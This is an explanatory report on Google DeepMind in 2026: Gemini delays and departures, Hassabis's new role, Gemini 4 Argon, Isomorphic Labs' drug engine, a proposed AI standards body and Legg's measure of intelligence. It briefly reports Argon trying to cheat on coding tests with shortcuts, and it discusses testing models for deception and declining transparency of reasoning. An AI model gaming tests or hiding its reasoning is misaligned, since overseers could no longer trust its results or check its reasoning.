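Google had started the year in a strong position. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat every rival model and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. Google unveiled its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised it for June. It missed that date and then another in mid-July. By August, Nolan counted three missed deadlines.

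Southern (2026) noted on 16 July, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, that Bloomberg had attributed the delay partly to the model's weakness at writing software. One DeepMind engineer traced the weakness to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and on agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. The engineer told Nolan that by the time a lab notices such a mistake, months have passed, and catching up "also becomes political".

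Coding ability mattered for more than programmers' tools. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code, its coding agent, to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write code. Google lacked the basis for this class of consumer products. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the strongest model Google had on sale, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

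Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, blamed Google's priorities. He told Li Jia (李佳), for *Gemini 3.5 Pro延迟发布、人才持续流失*, a Chinese report on the succession, that the company had put its resources into search and into models that handle images and sound as well as text. Google replied that reaching AGI requires work in several fields, including agents, robotics and world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves. It also set up an internal team, Code Strike, so it evidently accepted part of the criticism.

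None of this had hurt Google's revenue, which was up 24% to $120bn in the results it published on 22 July. Cloud revenue was up 82%. But spending on data centres had pushed free cash flow, the money left after investment, below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004. Google planned capital spending of up to $205bn, so its investors had reason to ask why its best model was late.

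#### The departures

In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two others who had worked on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

Employees gave Nolan several explanations. Rivals were offering a great deal of money, and some engineers wanted shares in labs that had not yet gone public. Others were frustrated at being behind. Google paid large retention bonuses to some staff, but one engineer described a long stretch of 60-hour weeks and a constant sense of crisis. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over the Pentagon contract.

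Company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The delay also contributed to the low morale, so the delays and the resignations probably made each other worse.

#### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google Brain, was the most senior person to leave. He left on the day of the reshuffle, after 27 years at Google, to start a company called Discovery Loop. In his message, Pichai named one colleague who was leaving with Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out that the start-up's website listed two more founders, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's technical co-leads. Shazeer had already left, so when Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, the last of the people who had led it with him were leaving.

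Discovery Loop aims to automate research, starting with machine learning. Its software is meant to propose an experiment, run it, read the result and try again, with thousands of these loops running at once. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the first funding round. Alphabet also invested, and Google is supplying the computing power for the first year. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. DeepMind's founders had once wanted much the same freedom that Dean gained by leaving Google.

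Alphabet's shares fell 4% that Wednesday. Some reports, including Nolan's first story, give 5%, but she published hers while the New York market was still open, and the price seems to have recovered a little by the close. Traders learned the news about Hassabis and the news about Dean within minutes of each other, so the fall doesn't measure what either man was worth to the company.

### Whether Hassabis chose to go

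Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had gradually been handing Gemini and the consumer strategy to Kavukcuoglu because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. When Albergotti interviewed Hassabis in June, he found him uninterested in talking about products, even successful ones.

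The claim about timing is well supported, since people with quite different sympathies agree on it. Li also reports that Kavukcuoglu had spent a year taking over model development and the big Gemini launches. One of the engineers who complained to Nolan about the reshuffle said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Hassabis wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

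Given this evidence, it is reasonable to see the August announcement mainly as a change of titles. Hassabis was already responsible for science and long-term strategy, and Kavukcuoglu for the models. Nolan wrote in her first report that the announcement formalised an existing shift. A Reuters source cited by the Cyprus Mail said Kavukcuoglu already worked more closely than Hassabis with Google Cloud, the business that earns most of Google's AI revenue. Senior executives there welcomed the appointment.

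But a gradual handover doesn't show whether Hassabis gave up his duties willingly. They may have bored him, or his boss may have preferred to deal with someone else. Albergotti's sources were close enough to Hassabis to know his mind, but they may also want to protect him. According to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026), Hassabis demanded more control and got it after an embarrassing failure of Google's AI image generator in 2024. That is odd behaviour for someone who never wanted to be an executive, though he may have grown tired of the job later.

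Three current employees and one former employee who spoke to Nolan thought Hassabis was losing influence. One engineer said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini, while Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement and was closely involved in the work. The former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office and visited California regularly. Another engineer said that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganisation. Some colleagues wondered whether Hassabis's new role was a first step towards leaving the company.

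The account of the mood comes from only four anonymous people, some of them exhausted. It fits the resignations, but it doesn't show that Pichai removed Hassabis because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Kavukcuoglu led model development while that model slipped, and Pichai promoted him. If the handover was under way by August 2025, it began before Gemini 3 put Google ahead and long before anything was late, so the delays can't have started it. They may have hurried the last step, as one of the engineers suspected. Dean's plans may have done so too, since he and his partners had settled on their company only weeks earlier and Google needed to say who would run Gemini without them.

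The most likely explanation is therefore that Hassabis wanted less of the job, Google wanted someone closer to its products, and a bad summer determined the timing. Whether he went willingly does not affect what he can now decide.

### London against Mountain View

One argument that power has moved to California is that Kavukcuoglu moved to Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, during the year before his promotion, and the oversight of Gemini moved with him. Constantin, drawing on a Bloomberg report, considers this the most important development of August and the direct line to Pichai the real promotion. *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that London engineers described a constant "background pressure" for work to shift to Mountain View, and that several worried the old firewall between the lab and its parent was breaking down. People involved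 in the union campaign feared that American managers would be harder to negotiate with.

A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View and said the lab remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay. The lab would also keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Most of that reply is about where people work, but the engineers were worried about where decisions are made. For Gemini, that is fairly clearly California, where Kavukcuoglu makes the decisions and reports to Pichai. The most senior person who stayed in London has become an adviser. Keeping all of the lab's London desks would not change this. The promise of research autonomy has more substance, but Google can withdraw it at any time.

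The engineers are less convincing where they imply that Google's people have defeated DeepMind's. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's most important AI work from Google's headquarters, had spent 13 years at DeepMind, most of them working with Hassabis. The people who left on 5 August included Dean and Le, both co-founders of Google Brain. But Kavukcuoglu's staff have lost a chief executive whose fame and personal following gave him some influence in arguments with Pichai. Kavukcuoglu may build a following of his own, but he starts with a lesser title and an office much closer to his boss.

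Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, expected the new arrangement to bring faster releases and a more focused set of products. Khan thought better language models would now be the obvious priority, whereas Hassabis had given a lot of attention to world models and health. Both spoke to Li in August, before there was a new model to judge by.

### Gemini 4

Eight weeks later, on 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a frontier model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". The announcement listed coding first, after a year in which staff and analysts had criticized the lab for neglecting it. According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Google put Argon through the American government's voluntary checks before release, and only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it at first.

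Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) reports that Google cancelled it. Google told Nolan in the second week of August that the model was still in testing, so it probably decided to drop the model in Kavukcuoglu's first two months. The cancellation is the best public example so far of a major decision made under the new arrangement, though nobody has said whether Kavukcuoglu, Pichai or both made it, or what Hassabis advised.

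On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Argon scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It can also write up to a million tokens (pieces of words) in one answer, up from 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model disappointing in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. Mills pointed out that developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks, so its use by outside programmers would be the better test.

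They got the chance on 13 October, when Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Kavukcuoglu's second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presented it as a model for people's hardest problems. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists the main results. Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures performance on finance, coding, legal and tax work. When Google's engineers used Argon, they submitted over 35% more code written with agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome browser team finished months of restructuring in weeks.

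Google also reported that outside testers who tried to get dangerous biological help from Argon succeeded on fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks they attempted, and that the model tried to cheat with shortcuts 2% of the time on coding tests. Vetted cybersecurity defenders can get a version of Argon without the usual limits on hacking, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google extended this access to hundreds more partners in October.

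The change at the top can't explain all this, because work on the model began earlier. In July, while Hassabis was still chief executive, Google said it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for the next generation, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and it is expensive to redo. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 by name in his farewell message. Kavukcuoglu was already leading the model's development before the reshuffle and finished it afterward, so Argon is better evidence of his technical leadership than of what the reshuffle achieved.

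Argon counts against the bleakest view of the summer, that Google could no longer build a leading model. It came out within ten weeks of the reshuffle and without Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer. It also fits what Wang and Khan expected of Kavukcuoglu, though one release is limited evidence. There is no sign yet that the shift towards products has displaced science. Google DeepMind published an atlas of the effects of DNA changes and a new weather model in September, and work on antimicrobial peptides in October. But such projects take years, so most of the decisions behind them must date from Hassabis's time.

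Events since August offer less evidence about why Hassabis moved. Kavukcuoglu puts his name to the models, and Hassabis writes about AGI for the DeepMind Institute. This would be true whether the two had agreed to divide the work or the company had eased Hassabis aside in favor of Kavukcuoglu. It would become clear which had happened if Hassabis advised against a release or contract that Kavukcuoglu wanted and Pichai had to choose between them.

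## Demis Hassabis and AGI as a tool for science

Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than most people who use the term. He gave his fullest recent account of it in a journal interview with his colleague James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). His definition, like the one in the institute's launch essay, requires AGI to match all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes and jets. Hassabis thinks nobody can be sure a system is general until it matches everything the brain can do.

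Such a system would have to be consistent. A model that solves olympiad mathematics problems but gets elementary sums wrong when someone rewords the question does not qualify, because a human mathematician would have no such gaps. It would also have to invent things, which Hassabis considers much harder. Solving a famous problem would not be enough, because the system would also have to think of problems worth solving.

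Hassabis's suggested test is to train a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems clearly could not do this. He would want to see several feats of this kind, such as inventing a game as elegant as Go, before treating a system as a candidate for AGI. An exhaustive search for flaws would follow.

Almost no human would pass the Einstein test, because Hassabis is measuring machines against the best that human minds have ever done. A model might also fail only because it had too little training data, since far less text survives from before 1910 than modern models train on.

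### How his date moved

Hassabis said in Davos in early 2026 that he expected AGI in five to ten years, according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*. By AGI he meant a system with every human cognitive ability, "and I mean all". He said current AI models had a "goldfish brain" because they could look something up online but forgot it after the session. He thought the field still needed several breakthroughs, including continual learning, long-term planning, and a way for models to focus on what matters in a long text instead of treating all of it equally.

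By May he had brought the date forward. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he put AGI at around 2030, give or take a year. His Davos range had begun in 2031. His reasons were that AI agents had become useful in people's work and that several technologies he had expected later were coming together. He did not say that anyone had made the breakthroughs on his Davos list.

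In July he wrote in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In August he told his staff that it felt close at hand. Neither statement gives a date, and he wrote the second in a message about why he was changing jobs, so the Stanford estimate is still the clearest statement of what he expects.

### His case for building it

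Hassabis still assumes that a lack of intelligence limits scientific progress, which is the idea behind DeepMind's mission statement. He points out that physicists have made little progress in fifty years on basic questions such as the nature of time and gravity, partly because they are so complex. General relativity supports his view, since Einstein needed a better idea far more than new measurements.

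But many fields are short of data, and better reasoning alone can't supply it. Astronomers couldn't check what Einstein's theory predicted about starlight until the eclipse of 1919. Hassabis accepts part of this objection. When he chooses a scientific problem for today's AI, he looks for an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good enough simulator for the system to learn from. For more than twenty years he has wanted to build a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for biologists to explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to check the results. He might begin with yeast, but researchers would still have to measure real cells well enough to build the simulation.

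His next claim is that general AI would relieve the shortage, but Hassabis himself has made the best objection to it. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI slowly in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have used parts of the work to build specialised systems to cure diseases. If so, curing diseases doesn't depend on AGI and is no reason to hurry its development. AGI would still be needed for the deepest questions, where nobody yet knows what to ask.

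Hassabis's timetable also conflicts somewhat with his picture of scientific work. He told Manyika that for the next decade or so, human experts would supply the hypotheses and AI would make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. But he now expects AGI around 2030, and a system that met his definition of AGI could supply the hypotheses too.

Hassabis thinks health is the best first use. In his August message, which Google published, he called it the "No.1 application of AI" and said he would use his new freedom to speed up Isomorphic Labs. But results in medicine come slowly. A new drug typically takes ten years and billions of dollars, and more than 90% of candidates fail, according to 凤凰网's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), a Chinese report on Isomorphic's first five years. Much of that time goes on human trials, which faster molecule design does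 not shorten, because doctors still have to wait to see whether patients get better or come to harm. Dubach wrote in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (2026) that the American drug regulator had never approved a drug discovered by AI.

Hassabis hopes to cut the cost of developing a new drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Isomorphic could then sell treatments in rich countries and find cures for neglected diseases without needing a return on them. But the billions cover trials and failed drugs as well as design, so he can reach his goal only if far fewer drugs fail. Better-designed molecules would help prevent failures caused by toxicity or by binding to the wrong target. Other drugs fail because the protein they target matters less to the disease than researchers thought, and even a molecule that fits the protein perfectly would not solve that problem.

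The last part of Hassabis's case is about public trust. He said at Stanford that the public was right to be concerned about AI and that the industry had to show clear benefits. "There should be 20 AlphaFolds," he said, and the field should stop talking about curing cancer and cure it. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, had just listed some likely causes of the public's hostility, including privacy, jobs and the size of technology companies. A cancer drug would address none of these worries. Hassabis's own example of AI's popularity also has little to do with breakthroughs like AlphaFold. He said AI was hugely popular with young people in India because they saw opportunities in it for themselves.

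Timing is also a problem. A drug that entered trials in 2027 would be unlikely to reach patients before the early 2030s. If Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive, companies will probably have built it by then, and the evidence meant to win people over will come too late for them to have a say.

### AlphaFold, his model case

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each begins as a chain of amino acids, in an order set by the organism's genes, and folds within milliseconds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. For fifty years biologists could easily read the chain but had no reliable way to calculate the shape, and working out a single shape in the laboratory could take years.

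An average protein could in theory take about 10^300 shapes, so no computer can try them all. But proteins don't fold at random. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that biologists had already published, and it learned which folds were plausible. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go by learning which moves were plausible and considering only those. Most people thought 150,000 examples were too few and that success was ten or twenty years away.

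The decisive test was CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organisers give competitors the amino acid chains of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 got a median score of about 92 out of 100, and scientists consider a score of around 90 comparable with a laboratory result. This is much stronger evidence than a company's demonstration, because outsiders chose the proteins and held the answers.

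DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science, and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Each prediction included confidence scores for the different parts of the structure. About three million researchers in 190 countries have used the results. Some of them work on neglected tropical diseases, and could start looking for drugs without first spending years determining the structures.

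AlphaFold 2 was less useful to drug makers than people might assume from the Nobel Prize. It predicted a single fixed shape for a protein, usually without other molecules attached. A chemist needs to know where on the protein a drug could attach, whether the protein will change shape when it does, and how tightly the two will bind. The drug must also dissolve, reach the right tissue and do no serious harm.

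AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, dealt with some of this by predicting how proteins fit with other molecules, including possible drugs. But later tests showed that it was less accurate on structures unlike those it had learned from, and many new drugs would have to work on such structures. Isomorphic wrote in February 2026 that understanding structures "alone was not sufficient" for real drug discovery on a computer.

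### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021 to design drugs, and he runs it with its president, Max Jaderberg. Its system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), is a set of AI models that work together on problems chemists normally handle one at a time.

Chemists often begin by testing a library of between 100,000 and a billion compounds against a protein, which can take months or years. If one binds, they spend more years adjusting it. There are around 10^60 possible small drug molecules, so even the largest library contains only a tiny fraction of them. IsoDDE does the early work on a computer. Given the protein's amino acid chain, it looks for pockets where a drug could attach. It predicts what the protein and a candidate molecule will look like together, then estimates how strongly they will bind. The engine generates new versions of the molecule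 and repeats the process. According to the Chinese report, Jaderberg says such a search takes days, after which chemists test the results in the laboratory.

Isomorphic published its results on 10 February 2026 in a technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The figures below come from a trade-press account, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and P2Rank is a widely used program for finding pockets.

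| Task | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein with a drug-like molecule attached | Success rate on the least familiar cases | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Shape of an antibody attached to its target | Share of highly accurate predictions, 334 new cases | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Strength of binding, FEP+ 4 benchmark | Correlation with measured strength | 0.85 | Physics-based simulation: 0.78 |
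| Strength of binding, OpenFE benchmark | Correlation with measured strength | 0.73 | Physics-based simulation: 0.72 |
| Strength of binding, CASP16 blind test | Correlation with measured strength | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | Precision-recall score, where 1 is perfect | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding hidden pockets | Precision-recall score, where 1 is perfect | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

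The first row matters most because it covers the weakness that made AlphaFold 3 unreliable for new drugs. IsoDDE still gets half of those cases wrong. It predicts binding strength clearly better than physics-based simulation on one benchmark and barely better on another. But it is much faster and does not need a laboratory structure to start from, so it is useful to chemists even when it is only slightly more accurate. Hidden pockets, which open only when a molecule attaches, remain very difficult to find. IsoDDE did find one on cereblon, the protein that thalidomide binds to, though other scientists had recently discovered it.

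Outside scientists were impressed by IsoDDE but annoyed by how little Isomorphic disclosed about it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops open-source versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called it an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's report explains very little about how the models work, and the company has no plans to explain more. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda wondered how much of the improvement came from the private data of Isomorphic's industrial partners. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that such data had been essential and expected others to catch up.

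This secrecy departs from the example of AlphaFold. Hassabis said at Stanford that giving AlphaFold's predictions away was obviously right, partly because DeepMind had trained it on public data and partly because no single organisation could have made full use of them. Both reasons apply to IsoDDE to some extent, since Isomorphic also trains on public data. But Isomorphic has to earn money from drugs, and rivals with the same engine could design them too. Keeping IsoDDE secret is a reasonable commercial decision, but it gives up the openness that spread AlphaFold's benefits so quickly.

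#### Partners and money

Isomorphic has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions. It added one with MSD (known in the US as Merck) on 19 November 2026. Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, reports that MSD will combine its own data with Isomorphic's engine to look for cancer drugs. MSD would develop and sell any resulting drugs, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). Such deals show that experienced buyers think the engine is worth trying. However, large drug companies make many speculative deals like these, and the headline sums usually depend on drugs reaching later stages.

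Two days before the MSD deal, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5bn. Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Andreessen Horowitz joined. Alphabet and other earlier backers, including the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, invested again. The company had raised $600m in March 2025 and $2.1bn in May 2026, bringing the total for the three rounds to $7.7bn, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company would not disclose its valuation.

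#### Whether trials have begun

The November announcement shows that no clinical trials of Isomorphic's drugs had begun, although some press reports in August had referred to such trials. In the announcement, Hassabis said the money would help drive the company's first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company described its positive results as preclinical, meaning they came from laboratory work before any tests on people. The results cover cancer, immune diseases and partners' projects, but the announcement contains no data from them.

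Isomorphic aimed to start its first trials by the end of 2025, then moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek. The funding announcement, made with six weeks of the year left, gave no date. A year's delay is common in drug development and is weak evidence of whether the molecules will work. But Hassabis has said that AI must prove its value in medicine, and so far Isomorphic's published evidence comes from benchmarks.

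### Standards, testing and a possible slowdown

Since August, Hassabis has also advised Pichai and helped to direct the DeepMind Institute. Both roles concern how companies and governments should handle AGI. His main proposal on safety is in the essay he published on 14 July, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. The institute republished it in September.

Hassabis blames competition for much of the danger. At Stanford he called the race between labs a prisoner's dilemma, because it rewards whoever skips the safety work. He sees a second race between the United States and China. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow to help, because rules written two years ago would address the wrong risks.

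In the essay, Hassabis proposes an American standards body for the most advanced models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokers, is funded by them and is overseen by a government agency. The AI body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This would apply to foreign and open models too, but less advanced models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

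The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and develop secret ones so that labs could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Hassabis hopes that other countries would use the American system as a starting point for shared international standards.

Hassabis spent months preparing for the essay's publication. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he first briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. He wanted the watchdog running before the end of 2026, with a mostly independent board. His timing was good. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without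 any established procedure. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute, because the administration had repeatedly said it did not want to license AI and a voluntary scheme at arm's length from government might suit it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a tougher scheme. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, because a federal agency would have the power to block models from the day the scheme began.

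Amodei's version fits Hassabis's diagnosis better. If careful labs lose ground to careless ones, a voluntary test gives the careless ones a further advantage of up to 30 days. Hassabis argues that labs will want the prestige of being called a frontier lab, but that seems a weak incentive compared with the money at stake. The better argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that nobody yet knows which tests work, and a bad compulsory test could block safe models while letting dangerous ones through. Even good tests before release would miss some of what worries Hassabis. He writes that systems that improve themselves are difficult to control, and a lab could run one internally for months before planning a release. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would cover that case, and the essay does not explain how the body would enforce a slowdown.

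Hassabis cannot put any of this into effect himself. The American government would have to give the body its legal powers, and the labs would have to pay for it, so he depends on his reputation and his access to people in Washington. At Isomorphic he can decide which drugs to develop and, if regulators agree, when to start testing them on patients, but he can only advise Kavukcuoglu to submit the next Gemini model to the proposed body.

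## Shane Legg and AGI as something to be measured

The two messages that Google published on 5 August 2026 do not mention Shane Legg. He had never run Google DeepMind, so he lost nothing in the reshuffle, and he was still its chief AGI scientist in September, when he became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute. Nothing public suggests that either post gives him authority over budgets or releases. Legg has spent much of his career on how to recognise AGI, whereas Hassabis talks mostly about what it could discover.

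### Preparing for a system that does not exist yet

As chief AGI scientist, Legg works on problems that product teams can leave for later, including how to keep AGI safe and how it would affect the economy. In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that he led its AGI Safety Council, an internal group that studies the risks and recommends precautions. He also co-wrote the long paper on AGI safety that the lab released that month. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper's strategy focused on preventing misuse and identifying dangerous capabilities early. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the paper an "admirable effort" but thought much more was needed.

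As a safeguard, Legg has long wanted capable systems to reason step by step about the ethics of an action before taking it, so that people can check the reasoning as well as the result. This works only if people can read the reasoning and it reflects what the system is doing. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two DeepMind researchers, addressed this in one of the institute's first essays. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of Legg's September interview with the Financial Times, they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency. Google had an interest in that criticism, since it announced its own Gemini 4 Argon two weeks later. But Shah and Dragan also suggested that regulation could help, which would presumably bind Google too.

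In the same interview, Legg described progress as "very, very fast". He said everyone involved still had to discuss how to carry out the slower releases that Dario Amodei had proposed. Legg told Curi science was a global community in which a breakthrough might come from China or Japan as well as the United States. If the same is true of AI research, a slowdown among American labs alone would gain only a limited amount of time.

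His team's work on the economy is more recent. Business Today (2026) reported in January that Google DeepMind was looking for a Chief AGI Economist in London. Google DeepMind advertised the post as Director AGI Economics, a role researching the future of scarcity and who would hold power and resources after AGI. Most labour economists study how a technology changes the demand for particular jobs, but this post also covers the possibility that human work in general loses much of its value. Alex Imas got the job in May and joined Legg's team, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026). By September he and Julian Jacobs had written the institute's review of eleven economic policies.

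In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from December 2025, Legg offered the rule of thumb that if someone can do a job remotely with only a laptop, AI will probably be able to do it. He thought plumbers would be safe for longer. He doubted that societies could go on distributing wealth mainly through wages. The rule helps identify exposed jobs, but it is little help in predicting how quickly employers will replace people, which also depends on cost, liability and whether customers trust a machine.

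### Intelligence as success in many environments

Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He did not know that Mark Gubrud had used it in a paper four years earlier, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate in Switzerland, proposed a way to measure how much general intelligence a machine has.

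They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then chooses its next action.

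In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter thought almost any game, test or problem could fit this form. They limited the total reward in each environment to 1 so that scores would be comparable.

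There are infinitely many possible environments, so they can't all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on this weighted average.

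To measure simplicity, they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A long random string has a high K because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

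Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there.

Suppose there were only three environments, with K of 2, 4 and 6. A specialist gets a perfect score in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.8 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
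|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 6 | 0.015625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If the specialist had mastered only the third environment, its total would have been less than 0.016. Legg and Hutter make this point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere.

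#### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, a theoretical computer that fixes the language. Suppose the shortest program for the first environment is one bit long on another machine instead of two, and the others stay the same. That environment's weight rises to 0.5. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.4625, so their order reverses although neither agent has changed.

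Switching reference machines changes Kolmogorov complexity, K, by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can translate one machine's language into the other's. That bound is good enough for many uses of K but not for this one, since a one-bit change in K doubles or halves a weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, but they had no elegant way of choosing one.

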